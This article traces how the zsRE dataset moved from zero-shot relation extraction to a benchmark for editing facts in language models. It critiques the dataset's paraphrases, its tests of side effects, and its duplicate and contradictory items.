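McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, turned ten language tasks into question answering so that a single model could learn them all. For translation, the model receives a passage and the question "What is the translation from English to German?" Levy et al. had already put relation extraction in this form. McCann and colleagues called the dataset QA-ZRE and kept its unseen relations, unanswerable questions and F1 measure. In one of their examples, the question is "Who is the illustrator of Cycle of the Werewolf?", and the sentence names both Stephen King, who wrote the book, and Bernie Wrightson, who illustrated it.

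Unlike BiDAF, their model generates its answer word by word. It can copy words from the text or the question, or choose them from a fixed vocabulary, and it writes "unanswerable" when it finds no answer. The best version trained only on QA-ZRE had an F1 of 20.0 on the validation set. Training jointly on all ten tasks raised the best score to 31.7, and starting with SQuAD before adding the others raised it to 34.7. BiDAF had reached 39.61 in 2017, but on test sets with different relations, so the comparison is rough.

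McCann and colleagues take the gain as evidence that learning several tasks helps a model generalize to new relations. But the best translation score fell from 26.0 to 16.1 when the model learned all the tasks together.

The scores from separate training are also weak evidence against Levy and colleagues' expectation that better reading models would be better at relation extraction. The simplest version of the model had an F1 of 48.2 on SQuAD and 20.0 on QA-ZRE, while the most elaborate version had 75.5 and 15.6. The validation set has 600 examples, so the four-point drop could be partly chance, but the large gain on SQuAD shows no sign of carrying over to QA-ZRE.

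### Other ways to describe a relation

Several later relation extraction methods still describe a relation in words but change the form of the description. Najafi and Fyshe trained a model to write the questions, so nobody has to write templates for a new relation. With this approach, a small language model far outscored BiDAF on unseen relations. *Zero-shot Triplet Extraction by Template Infilling* uses sentences with gaps instead of questions.

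Another approach is textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the Turing example, the system would judge whether "Turing obtained his PhD from Princeton" implies "Turing studied at Princeton". The system needs a candidate answer in advance, unlike in question answering, where it can find the second entity itself. Entailment therefore suits cases where both entities are known and only the relation is in doubt.

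### KILT and the name zsRE

*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) combined eleven datasets that require knowledge from Wikipedia and mapped them all to one August 2019 snapshot of it. It labels Levy and colleagues' dataset "zsRE", the name that later papers on model editing use.

KILT gives the model only the entity and the name of the relation, such as Turing and educated_at, without the original sentence. The model has to find the answer in 5.9 million Wikipedia articles or recall it from training. The sentence remains in the data as evidence for the answer. Petroni and colleagues removed the negative examples because every question has an answer somewhere in the full Wikipedia. They also merged the question templates for each entity-relation pair into a single item and kept the different wordings in an extra field.

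The test is still zero-shot, because Petroni and colleagues divided the relations at random into 84 for training, 12 for development and 24 for testing, the same numbers as in 2017. This gave 147,909 training, 3,724 development and 4,966 test items. Merging the templates alone would have left around three million items, so they probably started from a smaller part of the data. Their items have one correct answer on average, whereas the 2017 task required a set of answers.

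BART, a language model that answered without retrieving any text, got 9.14% of the zsRE test items in KILT right. RAG, which searches Wikipedia for relevant passages before answering, got 44.74%. BART scored 45.06% on T-REx, the other slot-filling dataset in KILT. One likely reason for the higher score is that T-REx doesn't reserve any relations for testing. T-REx also accepts several names for the same answer, which makes it easier.

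zsRE requires less searching than these scores suggest. Petroni and colleagues point out that looking up the entity by Wikipedia article title always finds the right page, because every fact came from the entity's own article. RAG ranked that page first only 53.73% of the time. A program could also get every answer right by consulting Wikidata. Petroni and colleagues knew of both shortcuts but wanted to test general systems that don't use them.

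### From extraction to editing

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) put zsRE to a new use in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They wanted to change a model's answer about one fact without affecting its other answers. A successful edit should also work when someone rewords the question, so they needed several questions with the same meaning to test it. They chose zsRE over better-known question sets because people had written such paraphrases for it.

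Nicola De Cao had also worked on KILT, and De Cao and colleagues use KILT's sizes for the "original" zsRE: 147,909 training items and 3,724 validation items. They were not interested in the zero-shot test, so they mixed the relations and split the data again. With all the paraphrases included, their version had 244,173 training items and 27,644 validation items.

That is about 1.8 questions per fact, far fewer than the ten or so templates per relation in 2017. The data was chosen for its human-written paraphrases, but only 30% of it had them. De Cao and colleagues supplied the missing paraphrases by back-translation, in which a program translates a question into German and back to get a new wording. They produced 25 versions of each question and discarded any that the model answered differently from the original. This removes many bad translations, but it must also remove some good paraphrases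 that were difficult for the model, which probably makes the test easier.

The model to be edited was a small version of BART, trained to answer the questions without any text, and it got 22.1% of them right. De Cao and colleagues took the new answers from the model's most probable answers, using those ranked below the most probable one. They did not use the correct answers from Wikidata, so a new answer can be false. They wanted plausible replacements, so that an edit to a head of state, for example, would put in another person instead of a random word.

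### The editing record

Two further papers gave the editing version its usual form. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, introduced an editing method called MEND and tested it on records with three parts:

- **The edit question** comes from zsRE, with a new answer that BART had suggested.
- **The paraphrase** is one of the back-translated questions from De Cao and colleagues.
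- **The unrelated question** is a random one, whose answer should stay the same.

In one published record, the edit question is "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?" and the new answer is "South America". The paraphrase is "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?", and the unrelated question is about which fictional work Dennis Rickman belongs to (*EastEnders*). Mitchell and colleagues also describe a deliberately false edit that changes Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley, California to Addis Ababa. They argue that such an edit still tests whether a method can change a person's birthplace.

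When the model being edited had been trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, Mitchell and colleagues took the unrelated question from that dataset rather than from zsRE.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same three parts to test their method, ROME, on 10,000 records. ROME needs no training examples, so they discarded the training set.

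The table shows how these changes apply to the Turing fact. The entries are illustrations, not actual records, and "Harvard" stands for a wrong answer that BART might suggest.

| Version | What the model receives | Expected answer | Test relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | "Where did Turing study?" and "Turing obtained his PhD from Princeton" | Princeton, copied from the sentence | Not in training |
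| Petroni and colleagues | Turing, educated_at | Princeton, from Wikipedia or memory | Not in training |
| De Cao and colleagues | "Where did Turing study?" | Harvard, after the edit | Also in training |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The same question, a paraphrase and an unrelated question | Harvard for the first two, no change for the third | Also in training |

By the last row, there is no text to extract an answer from and no unseen relation. The dataset is still called "zero-shot relation extraction", but it is no longer used to test relation extraction or zero-shot generalization.

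### Faults from 2017

Some problems with the editing version come from the original templates. One of the screenwriter templates is "Who directed x?" If a record treats this as a paraphrase of "Who wrote x?", a method that changes the writer but correctly leaves the director unchanged will lose points. Crowd workers also wrote some clumsy questions. For example, the wording of "To which fictional work does Dennis Rickman belong in?" probably comes from a 2017 template.

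These faults mattered less in the original task, where the model also had the sentence and could often guess the intended answer from it even if the question was slightly wrong. An editing test provides no such sentence, so it depends entirely on the questions.

### Faults added later

De Cao and colleagues tested the basic version of their editing method on human-written paraphrases and on paraphrases made by back-translation. The edited model gave the new answer to 92.06% of the human-written paraphrases but only 86.50% of the back-translated ones. They suspect that some of the back-translated paraphrases had a different meaning or were not fluent English.

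The random unrelated question is a weak test of side effects. An edit about Mount Andrews is unlikely to change a model's answers about *EastEnders*, but it might change its answers about other mountains. Meng and colleagues found that the model answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% afterward, for every method they tried. They concluded that this score is not sensitive to damage.

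They then built another dataset, CounterFact, which includes questions about closely related subjects. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, a question might be about the Louvre. The unedited model scored 78.1% on these questions, and the edited ones scored from 5.5% to 75.4%. The two datasets measure this slightly differently, but such a large contrast suggests that zsRE failed to detect real damage.

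The edits may also be too easy. Meng and colleagues repeat an earlier criticism that standard editing tests often use only new answers that were already likely outputs of the model. This applies to zsRE, where the new answers come from a model's list of predictions.

Mitchell and colleagues tried a method that leaves the model unchanged and stores each edited question with its new answer. It returns that answer whenever the model's internal representation of a later question is close enough to that of the stored question. The method succeeded on more than 99% of the zsRE edits, but on only 32% in a harder version of the test. A high score on the standard version can therefore come from recognising a reworded question, without any change to what the model has learned about the fact.

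Duplicates and contradictions are another problem. De Cao and colleagues made separate items from different wordings of the same fact, and each item could get its own new answer. Two items can therefore require different answers about the same fact, which is unfair to a method that has to apply both edits to one model. Removing items with conflicting answers cut one version of the data from 1,038 items to 743. In another version, removing redundant facts and poor paraphrases cut the total from 29,086 to 19,964.

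The largest reduction came from a test of prior knowledge, which left only 144 of 19,086 items. This suggests that many zsRE edits are a poor test of replacing something a model already knows. The removed items are not necessarily defective, because the result depends on the model as well as the data.

Some users have also misidentified the source of the data. A 2026 paper traces the questions to Natural Questions, but that is true, at best, of the unrelated questions in some versions. The edit questions come from the 2017 templates. Researchers were still testing new editing methods on the dataset in late 2026.
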